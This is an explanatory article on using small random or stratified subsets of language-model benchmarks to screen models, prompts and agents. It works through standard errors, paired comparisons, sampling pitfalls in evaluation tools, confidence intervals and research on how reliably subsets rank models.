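# Small evaluation subsets as cheap stand-ins for full language model benchmarks

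## What an early cut-off does and what it is meant to predict

An early cut-off is a decision to drop or rank competing language model systems before they have finished a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, agents (programs that let a model act over many steps) and prompts (standing instructions placed before each question). Running every system on every question is expensive, so developers often test each one on a small part of the benchmark, drop the weak ones and run only the rest on the full benchmark.

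Each question or task in the benchmark is an *item*. A *candidate* is whatever the developer is comparing, whether a model, a prompt, an agent or a particular configuration of one. A candidate's *full score* is its average over all the items in the benchmark, and its *subset score* is its average over the items it has run.

Suppose a developer has 50 prompts for one model and a benchmark of 1,000 items. Testing every prompt on every item takes 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 model calls. Screening the prompts on 50 items takes 2,500. If the developer then runs the best five prompts on the remaining 950 items, that adds 4,750 calls, for a total of 7,250, or less than 15% of the calls in a full comparison. The developer then has full scores for five prompts and a 50-item score for each of the other 45. If the best prompt was among those 45, the later stage can't identify it, because it tests only the five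 that were kept.

The cost of running a benchmark depends on its items. A question that needs one answer takes one call, but an agent may make hundreds of calls on a single task, and some benchmarks run every task more than once. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index of nine benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. Each model answers the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond once but makes five attempts at each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf. In AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, an agent may take up to 500 turns per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that this Anthropic model, released in September 2026, produced 110 million output tokens (word fragments) on the index. At $50 per million, the output alone costs about $5,500 for one candidate. Fifty such candidates would cost about $275,000, while the two-stage screen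 would cost about $40,000 if cost is proportional to the number of items.

Running a single agent benchmark can also cost thousands of dollars. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one agent's full run on the GAIA benchmark at between $7.80 and $2,829. Sometimes the number of candidates is a bigger problem than the price of evaluating each one. Pythia, a research project on how models change during training, released 154 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for each of 16 models, or 2,464 candidates in total. Evaluating that many checkpoints can cost more than training the models did.

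### Fidelity, and where the idea came from

*Fidelity* is how closely a reduced evaluation matches the full one. In the example, fidelity depends on the number of items: a 50-item run has low fidelity, and a 1,000-item run has the highest possible. *Multi-fidelity search* tests many candidates at low fidelity, then evaluates the promising ones at higher fidelity. The developer's two-stage screen is about the simplest version. Successive halving, covered in a later section, does the same thing in more stages.

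The idea developed in hyperparameter tuning, where a developer chooses settings before training a model, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. The only sure way to judge a setting is to train a model with it, which can take days. *LLMSYS-HPOBench* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation. Let f(x) be the performance of configuration x under the conditions that matter. A multi-fidelity method may also look up f(x, z), where z describes conditions that require fewer resources. In the tuning literature, z has usually meant training on part of the data, training for fewer epochs (passes through the data), or giving the model fewer input features, so the limited resource was training time or training data.

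For an early cut-off on a benchmark, x is the candidate and z is the number of items. The formula is the same, and many of the search methods still apply. But unlike cutting the training data, which produces a different model, cutting the test data leaves the model unchanged and makes the measurement less precise.

### Why a subset is not like a half-trained model

A partly trained model's score can be a systematically misleading guide to its final score. Suppose a developer compares two learning rates after a tenth of training. With the higher rate, the model has reached 70% accuracy and will finish at 74%, while with the lower rate it has reached 62% and will finish at 81%. A developer who chooses by the early scores will drop the better setting. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure those early scores more precisely.

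In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of error separately. They study bandit problems, in which a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and can consult either a cheap source or an expensive one. The margin of error for the expensive source has a single term for sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of readings n grows. The margin for the cheap source adds a mismatch correction for the gap between what that source measures on average and what the decision-maker wants to know. Earlier models mostly treated this mismatch as fixed, so that no number of cheap readings would remove it. Lu and colleagues let it shrink when the cheap source improves with use, as an automated judge might after more calibration. In both cases the mismatch needs its own correction, because more data of the same kind is not enough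 to remove it.

The second term is zero when the subset is drawn at random. The full score is the average of N marks. If a developer draws n of the N items at random, each item has probability n/N of being drawn, and a drawn item contributes its mark divided by n. Each item's expected contribution is therefore its mark divided by N, which is its share of the full score. For example, suppose a candidate gets two of three items right, for a full score of 2/3. The three possible subsets of two items score 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which average to 2/3. Each subset's score is off by a third or a sixth, but the errors average to zero, so the estimate is unbiased. The error in any one draw is due to chance, tends to shrink as the developer runs more items, and disappears once all of them have been run.

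A random subset gives an unbiased estimate of the full benchmark score, which is a real advantage over training-time proxies, but the estimate can still be inaccurate. A 50-item score can easily be several points off, and a model that has finished 95% of its training may well be a better guide to the finished model than ten random items are. The items also have to be drawn at random, because the first 50 in a file may all come from one topic. A subset picked as "representative" isn't guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate either. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, makes this point about methods that group similar items and keep one from each group.

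The other conditions must also stay the same. Ling and colleagues want the small run and the full run to use the same judges, prompts, decoding settings (the rules by which a model picks each next word) and agent software. Cutting back on several of these at once brings the mismatch back. Some of the settings that Wu and colleagues list as cheaper to run, such as shorter prompts or fewer chunks of a document, have this problem. One factor in their data is the number of texts that a system has to search for its answer. Searching a small collection is easier than searching a large one, so a developer who uses a smaller collection changes the task rather than just sampling it.

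Many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so two full runs of the same candidate can produce different scores. Ling and colleagues therefore distinguish between recovering one particular table of results and estimating a candidate's expected accuracy. Even a full run only estimates expected accuracy, because it uses a sample of the answers the candidate could give.

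### Four things a developer may want to predict

A developer may want a subset to predict any of four things: each candidate's full score, the ranking of all the candidates, the best candidate, or performance on items outside the benchmark. Ling and colleagues include this choice in their definition of the problem. A full evaluation turns a set of outcomes into a result, while a compressed evaluation is used to estimate the same result from fewer outcomes, to within some tolerance. What counts as a small difference depends on which result the developer needs, since, as Ling and colleagues write, "finding a winner need not recover every score".

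Each of the first three targets has a natural measure of failure.

The *estimation gap* is the absolute difference between a candidate's predicted and true full scores. If the subset score is 70% and the full score is 80%, the gap is 10 points.

*Kendall's tau* measures the agreement between two rankings. Take every pair of candidates, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs. With three candidates there are three pairs. If one ranking is X, Y, Z and the other is Y, X, Z, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. (Ties need a small adjustment.)

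*Regret* is the difference in full score between the best candidate and the one chosen. If the best candidate has a full score of 80% and the developer picks one with 78%, the regret is 2 points. Bandit theorists often use the word for a running total. Lu and colleagues, for example, add up the loss over every query, weighted by the query's cost. For a developer who tests first and then deploys one prompt, only the loss from the final choice matters.

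The measures can give very different results. Here are four prompts with their full scores, in percent, and the scores they might get on three draws of 50 items.

| | Full score | Subset P | Subset Q | Subset R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| Prompt B | 78 | 68 | 80 | 66 |
| Prompt C | 70 | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| Prompt D | 64 | 54 | 64 | 70 |
| Average estimation gap | | 10 | 1 | 6 |
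| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Regret of picking the top scorer | | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Subset P happened to contain hard items, which lowered every prompt's score by ten points. Because all four prompts were tested on the same questions, their ranking did not change. A developer could still use the subset to choose among the prompts, but one who had to show that the system reaches 75% would wrongly conclude that it does not.

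Subset Q has by far the best score estimates, but it is the only one of the three with the wrong winner. A and B are so close that an error of two points each was enough to swap them. This matters if the developer needs to know which prompt is best, but choosing the wrong one loses only two points, which most developers with a product to ship would accept. Subset R has the right winner but puts all the other prompts in reverse order, so tau falls to zero even though there is no regret.

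Tau is an especially poor guide to the winner when there are many candidates, because it gives every pair the same weight. Fifty prompts make 1,225 pairs, so a subset that swaps only the best two still has a tau of 0.998, the same as if it had swapped only the worst two. Ling and colleagues therefore want a ranking checked for both overall correlation and reversals among close candidates, and a choice of winner checked by its own error rate.

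An early cut-off that keeps several candidates can work without accurate scores, the right winner or a correct full ranking. Suppose the developer uses the subset only to halve the field and then runs the two remaining prompts in full. The survivors are A and B on P and Q, and A and D on R. Prompt A survives every time, and the full run then picks it. Each subset would have worked as a screen, even though the scores on P were ten points off, the winner on Q was wrong and the ranking on R was worthless below first place. Close agreement with the full ranking can therefore be the wrong requirement for a screening run. The relevant measure is how often the screen eliminates a good candidate.

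Even running the whole benchmark does not settle the fourth target, which is how the prompts compare on the questions users will actually ask. The benchmark's 1,000 questions are at best a sample of those. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 fresh questions, and prompt A scores 74% on them and prompt B 77%. This could happen if whoever wrote A had read the benchmark's items and fitted the wording to them. A developer who relied on the full run would then have picked the wrong prompt, while one who relied on subset Q would have picked the right one by luck. Even without such fitting, two candidates that are two points apart on one set of 1,000 items can swap ranks on the next. If a difference is too small to carry over to other questions, it makes little sense to run the last few hundred items to detect it.

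### The field since 2023

Early studies tried to predict different things, so their results are hard to compare. Hugging Face's article describes the main ones. In 2023 Yotam Perlitz and colleagues studied HELM, a Stanford suite of 42 test scenarios on which evaluating 30 models had cost roughly $100,000. They found that 100 to 200 times less computation gave nearly the same ranking of models. The same year Rajan Vivek and colleagues ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, an older language test, using between 1 and 30 examples. In 2024 tinyBenchmarks estimated full scores instead of rankings. With 100 chosen items, it came within about 2% on MMLU, an exam of some 14,000 questions. None of these results shows how often a developer who kept only the top scorer would have kept the right model.

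The literature has grown quickly since then. Ling and colleagues found 119 papers up to August 9, 2026. Their catalogue dates 8 to 2024, 41 to 2025 and 70 to roughly the first seven months of 2026, with preprints from 2023 listed under their year of formal publication. Fifty-one of the papers shrink a single benchmark to a fixed subset, and 14 do so across several benchmarks together. Another 36 are adaptive, meaning that results so far determine which item comes next or when to stop. The remaining 18 are mainly analyses of how redundant benchmarks are and when such shortcuts can be trusted, though some also propose methods. A good part of the work in the catalogue reduces human reviewers' time or calls to an automated judge, but not the number of model answers.

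For the other 101 papers, the catalogue records what each method outputs. Only 16 of these methods return a decision, such as which candidate is best or whether one passes a threshold. Nearly all the others return scores, rankings or both. A developer who drops 45 prompts after 50 items is making a decision, but most of the published evidence on small subsets is about the related task of estimating scores or rankings.

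## Where the error of a small subset comes from

A random subset gives the right full score on average, but a single draw may contain too many hard or easy items, which makes its score too low or too high. The typical size of this error depends on how many items the developer draws and on the candidate's full score.

Suppose each answer earns a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the candidate's full score is p. The mark on a randomly chosen item averages p. It is 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the *standard error* is the square root of the result:

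standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a candidate with a full score of 70%, the score on a random 50-item subset has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, or 6.5 points. About 95% of such subsets give scores within 1.96 standard errors of the full score, or between 57% and 83%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

The formula treats the draws as independent, but a developer who draws 50 items from a benchmark of N doesn't draw the same item twice. Each right answer drawn leaves slightly fewer right answers among the remaining items, so the marks partly balance each other out. Let c be the covariance between two different draws, which measures how far they move together. If the developer drew all N items, the total would be the same every time, so its variance, Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)c, must be zero. That gives c = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). With this c, the variance of a subset score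 becomes

p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The second factor is the *finite-population correction*. With N = 1,000, it barely matters at 50 items, where it lowers the standard error from 6.5 points to 6.3. At 900 items it lowers the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5, and at 1,000 items it reduces it to zero.

The correction applies to predicting the full score, which depends only on those N items, but not to predicting accuracy on new items. The error on new items has two parts. The first is the gap between the subset score and the full score, with a variance of roughly p(1 − p) × (1/n − 1/N). The second is the gap between the full score and accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark, with a variance of roughly p(1 − p)/N. Together they come to p(1 − p)/n, the variance without the correction. After running all 1,000 items, the developer knows the 70% candidate's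 full score exactly, but the estimate of its accuracy on new questions still has a standard error of 1.4 points.

Statistical advice on benchmarks usually concerns how models would score on new questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) makes the same assumption in its tests, and notes that without it the gap between two models on a finished benchmark is a fixed number, so there is nothing to test.

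### Two candidates on the same items

A comparison is less noisy when both candidates run the same items, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. For each item, the difference in score is +1 if only candidate A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average difference over the full benchmark is the gap in full score, g. The squared difference is 1 where the candidates disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the disagreement rate, d. The variance of the difference is its average square minus the square of its average, or d − g². The standard error of the gap measured on n shared items is therefore √((d − g²)/n).

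Suppose A has a full score of 70% and B 67%, and they disagree on 15% of items. A alone is right on 9% and B alone on 6%. The variance is 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.1491. A normal distribution is above zero 80% of the time when its average is 0.8416 standard errors above zero. For the subset to put A ahead 80% of the time, the developer therefore needs

n = 0.8416² × 0.1491/0.03² ≈ 117 shared items.

If each candidate gets its own random items, their per-item variances add up to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.4311, and each needs about 339 items. That is 678 model calls instead of 234. Sharing items saves more when the candidates disagree less often. At a disagreement rate of 35%, they need about 275 shared items. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 43.2% of items, d − g² would also be 0.4311, and sharing items would save no model calls.

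These figures all use the normal approximation and leave out the finite-population correction. With 117 items, the candidates differ on only 17 or 18 and tie about 7% of the time. The approximation in effect counts half of those ties as correct, so A is strictly ahead in only about 76% of draws. Leaving out the correction, on the other hand, overstates the number of items needed. If the benchmark has 1,000 items and the developer only wants to predict the order on the full run, about 105 shared items are enough instead of 117.

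Being right 80% of the time may be enough for screening, but it is a low standard for claiming that one model beats another. Miller's sample-size formula is for a test that reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none and detects a real one 80% of the time. Using it replaces 0.8416² with (1.96 + 0.8416)², which is 11 times as large, so the number of items needed rises from 117 to about 1,300.

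Kotawala used the same standard on 40 pairings of small open models across four benchmarks. Testing both models on the same items cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, ranging from 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, including G\*Power, return the number of items for each of two separate groups. Users who try to adapt that number to shared items by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' item scores get about half the right number. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, they would plan for 515 items when they need 1,028.

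### The first items in the file

The formulas above hold only if the developer draws the items at random. Evaluation tools usually have an option for running fewer items, but it doesn't always select them at random.

According to UK AISI's *Options*, the `--limit` option in Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes either a maximum, such as 10, or a range, such as 10-20. Shuffling is a separate option, which is off by default when Inspect reads a file, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset*. A developer who sets only a limit of 50 will therefore get the first 50 items. UK AISI's *Datasets* explains how to shuffle with a fixed seed, a number that makes the random order repeatable. Using the same seed for every candidate gives them all the same random items.

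Another widely used tool, lm-evaluation-harness, also has a `--limit` option. Its *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* describes the option as a cap on the number of examples per task, without saying that the choice is random, and warns users never to report the results as benchmark scores. To be sure of a random subset, a developer can use a separate argument to specify which examples to run. By default, Comet's prompt optimizer sorts the item IDs, shuffles them with a seed and takes the first n. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* also describes a function that limits the number of items and shuffles them. The shuffle has to come before the cut, because shuffling only the first 50 items still leaves the same 50.

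If a benchmark file is ordered by topic, difficulty or source, its first items may not represent the whole. Suppose the first 400 of 1,000 items are algebra and the other 600 are history, and model A beats model B by six points on algebra but loses by six on history. A will tend to lead after 50 items and lead more convincingly after 400, yet B wins the full benchmark by 1.2 points. Running more algebra items gives a more precise estimate of the gap on algebra, but that estimate moves toward the full benchmark result only once the run reaches history.

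Running the cheapest tasks first can have the same effect. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public results for four agents on tau-bench, which tests customer-service tasks in airlines, retail and telecoms. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never contained the required share of each domain. In five of the 12 directed comparisons, one agent beat the other by more than five points on the full benchmark, and the cheapest quarter missed four of these differences. Four agents are too few to show how often this happens elsewhere.

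### Subtasks and stratified sampling

A random draw can still miss part of a benchmark. If a subtask has 20 of the 1,000 items, a random subset of 50 contains none of them about 35% of the time. The standard error already accounts for this variation, which shrinks as the subset grows. But a developer can't use such a draw to measure how a candidate model does on that subtask.

In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the items into groups, or strata, and draws at random from each in proportion to its size. Suppose a candidate scores 95% on one half of a benchmark and 45% on the other, for a full score of 70%. The variance of a mark is 0.21, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the halves and 0.1475 from differences between items within them. Taking 25 items from each half removes the variance between halves and lowers the standard error of a 50-item subset from 6.5 points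 to 5.4. The developer would need about 71 items to do as well with simple random sampling.

In a paired comparison, stratification helps only if the gap between the candidates differs from group to group. Suppose the candidates at 70% and 67% disagree on 35% of items, and the stronger one is 20 points ahead on one half of the items and 14 behind on the other. Even then, stratifying lowers the number of shared items needed only from 275 to about 252. Grouping items by wording also helps little if candidates perform the same in each group. Ling and colleagues point out that items with very different texts may still test similar abilities.

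If the developer instead takes the same number of items from every group, they need to weight each group's score by the group's size. A developer can sample this way by accident, because the limit in lm-evaluation-harness applies to each task separately. Suppose a suite has one task with 900 items, on which a candidate scores 80%, and one with 100 items, on which it scores 40%. The score over all items is 76%. With 50 items from each task, the plain average will be around 60%, and taking 100 from each won't change that. Weighting the two task scores by 900 and 100 removes the bias.

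Evaluators can choose how strictly a subset must match the benchmark's mix of tasks. Huang's main rule requires at least one task from every group and, for larger groups, at least their proportional share, rounded down. Simple random samples containing a quarter of the tasks broke this rule 99.96% of the time on both AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, and SWE-bench Lite, where they fix bugs in software repositories. A sample fails if it falls even one task short in a single group, so this failure rate doesn't mean that nearly all the samples gave misleading scores.

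### Items that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one repository. A model that misinterprets a passage may get every question about it wrong, so a second question about that passage adds less information than a question about a different one.

If m items come from each source and ρ is the correlation between marks on items from the same source, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. It rises from 1 when ρ is 0 to m when ρ is 1, at which point each source counts as a single item however many it supplies.

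*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing several problems from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. For a small mathematics model, the standard deviation of scores across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much precision as 13 unrelated problems. With the number of templates fixed, going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

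The square root of this design effect is 2.8, but Qiu measured a 3.5-fold increase in the standard deviation. The difference comes from the finite-population correction. Drawing from 100 templates uses a large share of the pool, which makes that score unusually precise and the ten-template score's standard deviation larger by comparison.

Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than tasks from the same template. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks in the same repository. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of size, also lowered the average score by three to four points, because it changed the mix of tasks. Weighting the results by task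 difficulty removed most of this bias.

Whether related items are a problem depends on how the developer draws the subset and what the score is for. If the developer draws individual items at random and wants only the full benchmark score, the simple formula with its finite-population correction is right even if some items are related. The design effect matters when the developer draws whole families of related items, for instance to avoid setting up many software environments. It also matters when the aim is to predict performance on new passages or repositories. In that case even a full run leaves some error, because the benchmark has a limited number of sources. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

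A small correlation can have a large effect when the families are big. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. For the models ranked fourth and fifth in Kotawala's data, a correlation of 0.036 in the paired differences raised the number of items needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The correction makes sense only if the 14 subjects are meant to represent other subjects too. A developer interested only in these 14 can stratify by subject and omit the correction.

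### Different answers from the same candidate

*Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt's score as noisy even when it is measured on all the available items, because the answers a prompt produces vary from run to run.

Miller splits the variance of a model's score on one item into two parts. If the model solves item i with probability xᵢ, the first part is the variance of xᵢ across items, which reflects differences in difficulty. The second is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which reflects randomness in the model's answers. With one answer per item, the two parts add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy, so the simple standard error already includes run-to-run noise. Both parts are divided by n in the variance of the average score over n items. But the finite-population correction applies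 only to the first, so some of the second remains even after a full run.

Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the noise variance from randomness in the answers averages 1/6. Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides the noise variance by K, so two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the differences between items remain.

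For the same number of calls, new items give a lower variance than repeats. One answer to each of 100 items gives a variance of (1/12 + 1/6)/100 = 0.0025. Two answers to each of 50 give (1/12 + 1/12)/50 = 0.0033. Repeats make sense once the developer has run out of items, or when setting up an item takes far more work than another attempt at it.

Testing candidates on the same items doesn't cancel this noise, because each candidate's answers vary randomly and independently. In the same example, two runs of the same candidate disagree on a third of the items. Over 100 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.8 points. Running one candidate twice takes little compute and shows how large a gap can arise between identical systems.

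Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model always answers a true-or-false question correctly if it was right 60% of the time at normal temperature, and always incorrectly if it was right 40% of the time. If the probabilities of a right answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this removes the random noise but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays the same and repeating questions no longer helps. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score also rises from 67% to 75%. For tests where the model answers in a single token, Miller suggests scoring the probability it gives to the right answer, which removes the random noise without changing the temperature.

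### Wrong marks and changed settings

Adding items doesn't remove the error from an unreliable grader. Suppose an automated judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A candidate with a true accuracy of 70% will score 69% on average (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), and one with a true accuracy of 67% will score 66.9%. Their order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.1. Even if the two candidates still disagree on 15% of items, the developer needs about 240 shared items instead of 117.

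A judge that treats candidates differently can do more damage. If it accepts 10% of A's wrong answers but 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently, A averages 66% and B 70.2%, even though A is more often right. Running the full benchmark makes the developer more certain of the wrong order. The subset still predicts the full run's scores accurately because both use the same judge, but neither shows which candidate is more often right. Stratified sampling can't fix this either. Ling and colleagues describe methods that use human marks on a small sample of the answers to check the judge or correct the estimate.

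Differences in settings between the small run and the full one also cause an error that adding more items doesn't remove. Some are easy to overlook. In lm-evaluation-harness, asking for zero worked examples in the prompt isn't always the same as leaving the option out, because a task may have its own default. Scores can also change if the filter that extracts the final answer doesn't match how the model writes its answers, or if a chat model doesn't get its prompts in the conversation format it expects. Inspect lets a developer limit the tokens, messages or time for each item. Lowering one of these limits to save money on a first screen may cut off a candidate that reasons at length but would have done well in the full run.

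### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The true p is unknown, so the formula uses the observed score instead. It also assumes that subset scores are normally distributed around p. Both approximations work badly when the subset has few items or the score is near 0% or 100%.

A candidate with a true accuracy of 95% will get all 20 items in a small subset right about 36% of the time. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the interval is a single point at 100%, which misses the true value. If the candidate gets 19 of 20 right, the upper end of the interval is an impossible 105%. A lucky draw that raises a high score also lowers the estimated error, so the interval is narrowest in many of the cases where it should be wide.

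Bootstrapping doesn't fix this. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed marks and measures how much their averages vary. If all 20 marks are correct, every new sample will be all correct too, so the estimated error will be zero.

The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by using a separate standard error for each possible true accuracy p. It includes every p whose distance from the observed score is at most 1.96 times the standard error for that p.

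| Items right | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 57–83% | 56–81% |
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% |

A Bayesian interval works about as well. If the developer first treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the distribution for the model's accuracy after s right answers and f wrong ones is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

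Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The normal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller sets. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95%. The choice of interval hardly matters for a mid-range score on 50 items, as the table shows, but there is little reason to use the normal interval on a small subset because the better ones take no more effort.

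None of these intervals accounts for correlation between related items. On the ten-template version of GSM-Symbolic, Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%, but ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Coverage reached 93% when Qiu estimated the correlation from separate earlier results and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect.

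In a paired comparison, an exact test can replace the normal approximation. It uses only the items on which the two candidates disagree. If the candidates are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose A and B disagree on eight of 50 items and A wins seven. For equally good candidates, the chance of a result at least this lopsided is 3.4% under the normal version, McNemar's test, and 7% under the exact test. A developer using the common 5% cut-off would therefore declare A the winner with McNemar's test but not with the exact test.

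The normal test and the exact test can disagree even on a large benchmark if the result is close to the cut-off. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on HellaSwag's 10,042 items, with a p-value of 4.9% under the normal test and 5.4% under the exact one, on either side of the 5% cut-off. In simulations with 500 items, Kotawala tried five tests, and all had false-alarm rates within about one point of 5%, though the exact test detected slightly fewer real differences. These rates hold for two candidates and a number of items that the developer chose in advance. Picking the top scorer from many candidates, or checking the results repeatedly during a run, requires further adjustment.

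## How rankings change as more items are run

A developer comparing 50 models has 1,225 pairs to put in order. Twenty items are enough to order some pairs with confidence, while others are still uncertain after 900, so a ranking taken partway through a run is more reliable for some pairs than for others. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models must be before a subset of a given size puts them in the right order.

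### Sorting pairs by their gap

The researchers took their data from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which had already stored each model's answer to each item, so they could score the models on any subset without running them again. From the 470 official models on the leaderboard's second version, they used those with complete results: 447 for MMLU-Pro, 409 for BIG-bench Hard (24 difficult reasoning tasks) and 420 for GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). For MMLU, they used 366 models from the first version.

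Each trial split the benchmark into random halves and chose a subset of 10 to 1,000 items from one half. It also split the models, usually into 300 source models, whose answers could guide the choice of items, and 50 target models, which were then ranked using the subset. Four of the six methods choose items deliberately: Anchor Points (Rajan Vivek and colleagues' method); tinyBenchmarks; a method that samples from groups of items on which the source models are similarly confident; and one that looks for items as different from each other as possible. The other two draw at random, either from the whole pool or in equal numbers from every subtask. The main results are averages over 50 trials.

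To build an *agreement curve*, they took every pair of target models and calculated the gap between their full scores. They sorted the pairs into buckets half a point wide, so the 2-point bucket holds gaps from 1.75 up to 2.25. Within each bucket, they counted how often the model with the higher full score also had the higher subset score. If a bucket holds 40 pairs and the subset orders 26 correctly, agreement at that gap is 65%. The curve plots agreement against the gap.

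The *minimum detectable ability difference* (MDAD) summarises the curve as the centre of the lowest bucket in which agreement reaches 80%. A subset with an MDAD of 5 usually can't be relied on to order two models that are 3 points apart. The paired formula in the previous section gives a similar figure for one pair with a known disagreement rate, but the MDAD needs no assumption about that rate because it is calculated from the observed orders.

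This definition counts a tie on the subset as a failure, which makes very small random subsets look worse. Two equally good models that disagree on 30% of items will tie on about 23% of random 10-item subsets, but on only 7% of 100-item ones. Anchor Points rarely produces ties because it averages the probabilities a model gives to the right answers, rather than scores of 0 or 1. A small random subset is more useful than its MDAD suggests to a developer who would keep both models after a tie.

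In most of these comparisons, the "full" score is the score on the half of the benchmark from which the subset came. That makes little difference for MMLU-Pro, where half the benchmark is about 6,000 items. But half of GPQA is only 224 items, so the largest GPQA subset, with 200 items, contains 89% of the items used to calculate the "full" score.

### From 10 items to 1,000

With 10 items, the best method, Anchor Points, could reliably order models only if they were at least 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. The other methods needed a gap of almost 15 points on BIG-bench Hard. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5 points and uniform random sampling needed 20.

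When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no 10-item subset ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, many methods, including random sampling, were right more than 90% of the time. Once Yauney and colleagues drew about 250 items from the three larger benchmarks, random sampling did about as well as the other methods, and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less.

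The advantage of choosing items over sampling them at random shrinks as the subset grows from 50 to 100 items. With 50 items from MMLU-Pro, the MDAD was 6.6 points for random sampling, 5.2 for tinyBenchmarks and 4.1 for Anchor Points. With 100 items, it was 4.4 for random sampling and 3.7 for both tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points. The 95% intervals range from about ±0.5 points to more than ±1 point, so the differences between methods are less certain than the improvement from more items. Using more source models to choose the items helped less than adding even a few items to the subset.

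For some developers, 250 items may be too few. By the paired formula, an MDAD of 4.4 at 100 random items implies that the models disagree on just under 30% of items. At a disagreement rate of 30%, ordering two models 2 points apart correctly 80% of the time takes about 530 items. Close pairs on the leaderboard may disagree less often, perhaps because some are versions of the same model. The definition of the MDAD also lowers the 250-item estimate slightly, because it uses the first bucket to reach 80%, even if that bucket did so by chance. Developers can check the disagreement rate among their own candidates after running them all on the same few dozen items.

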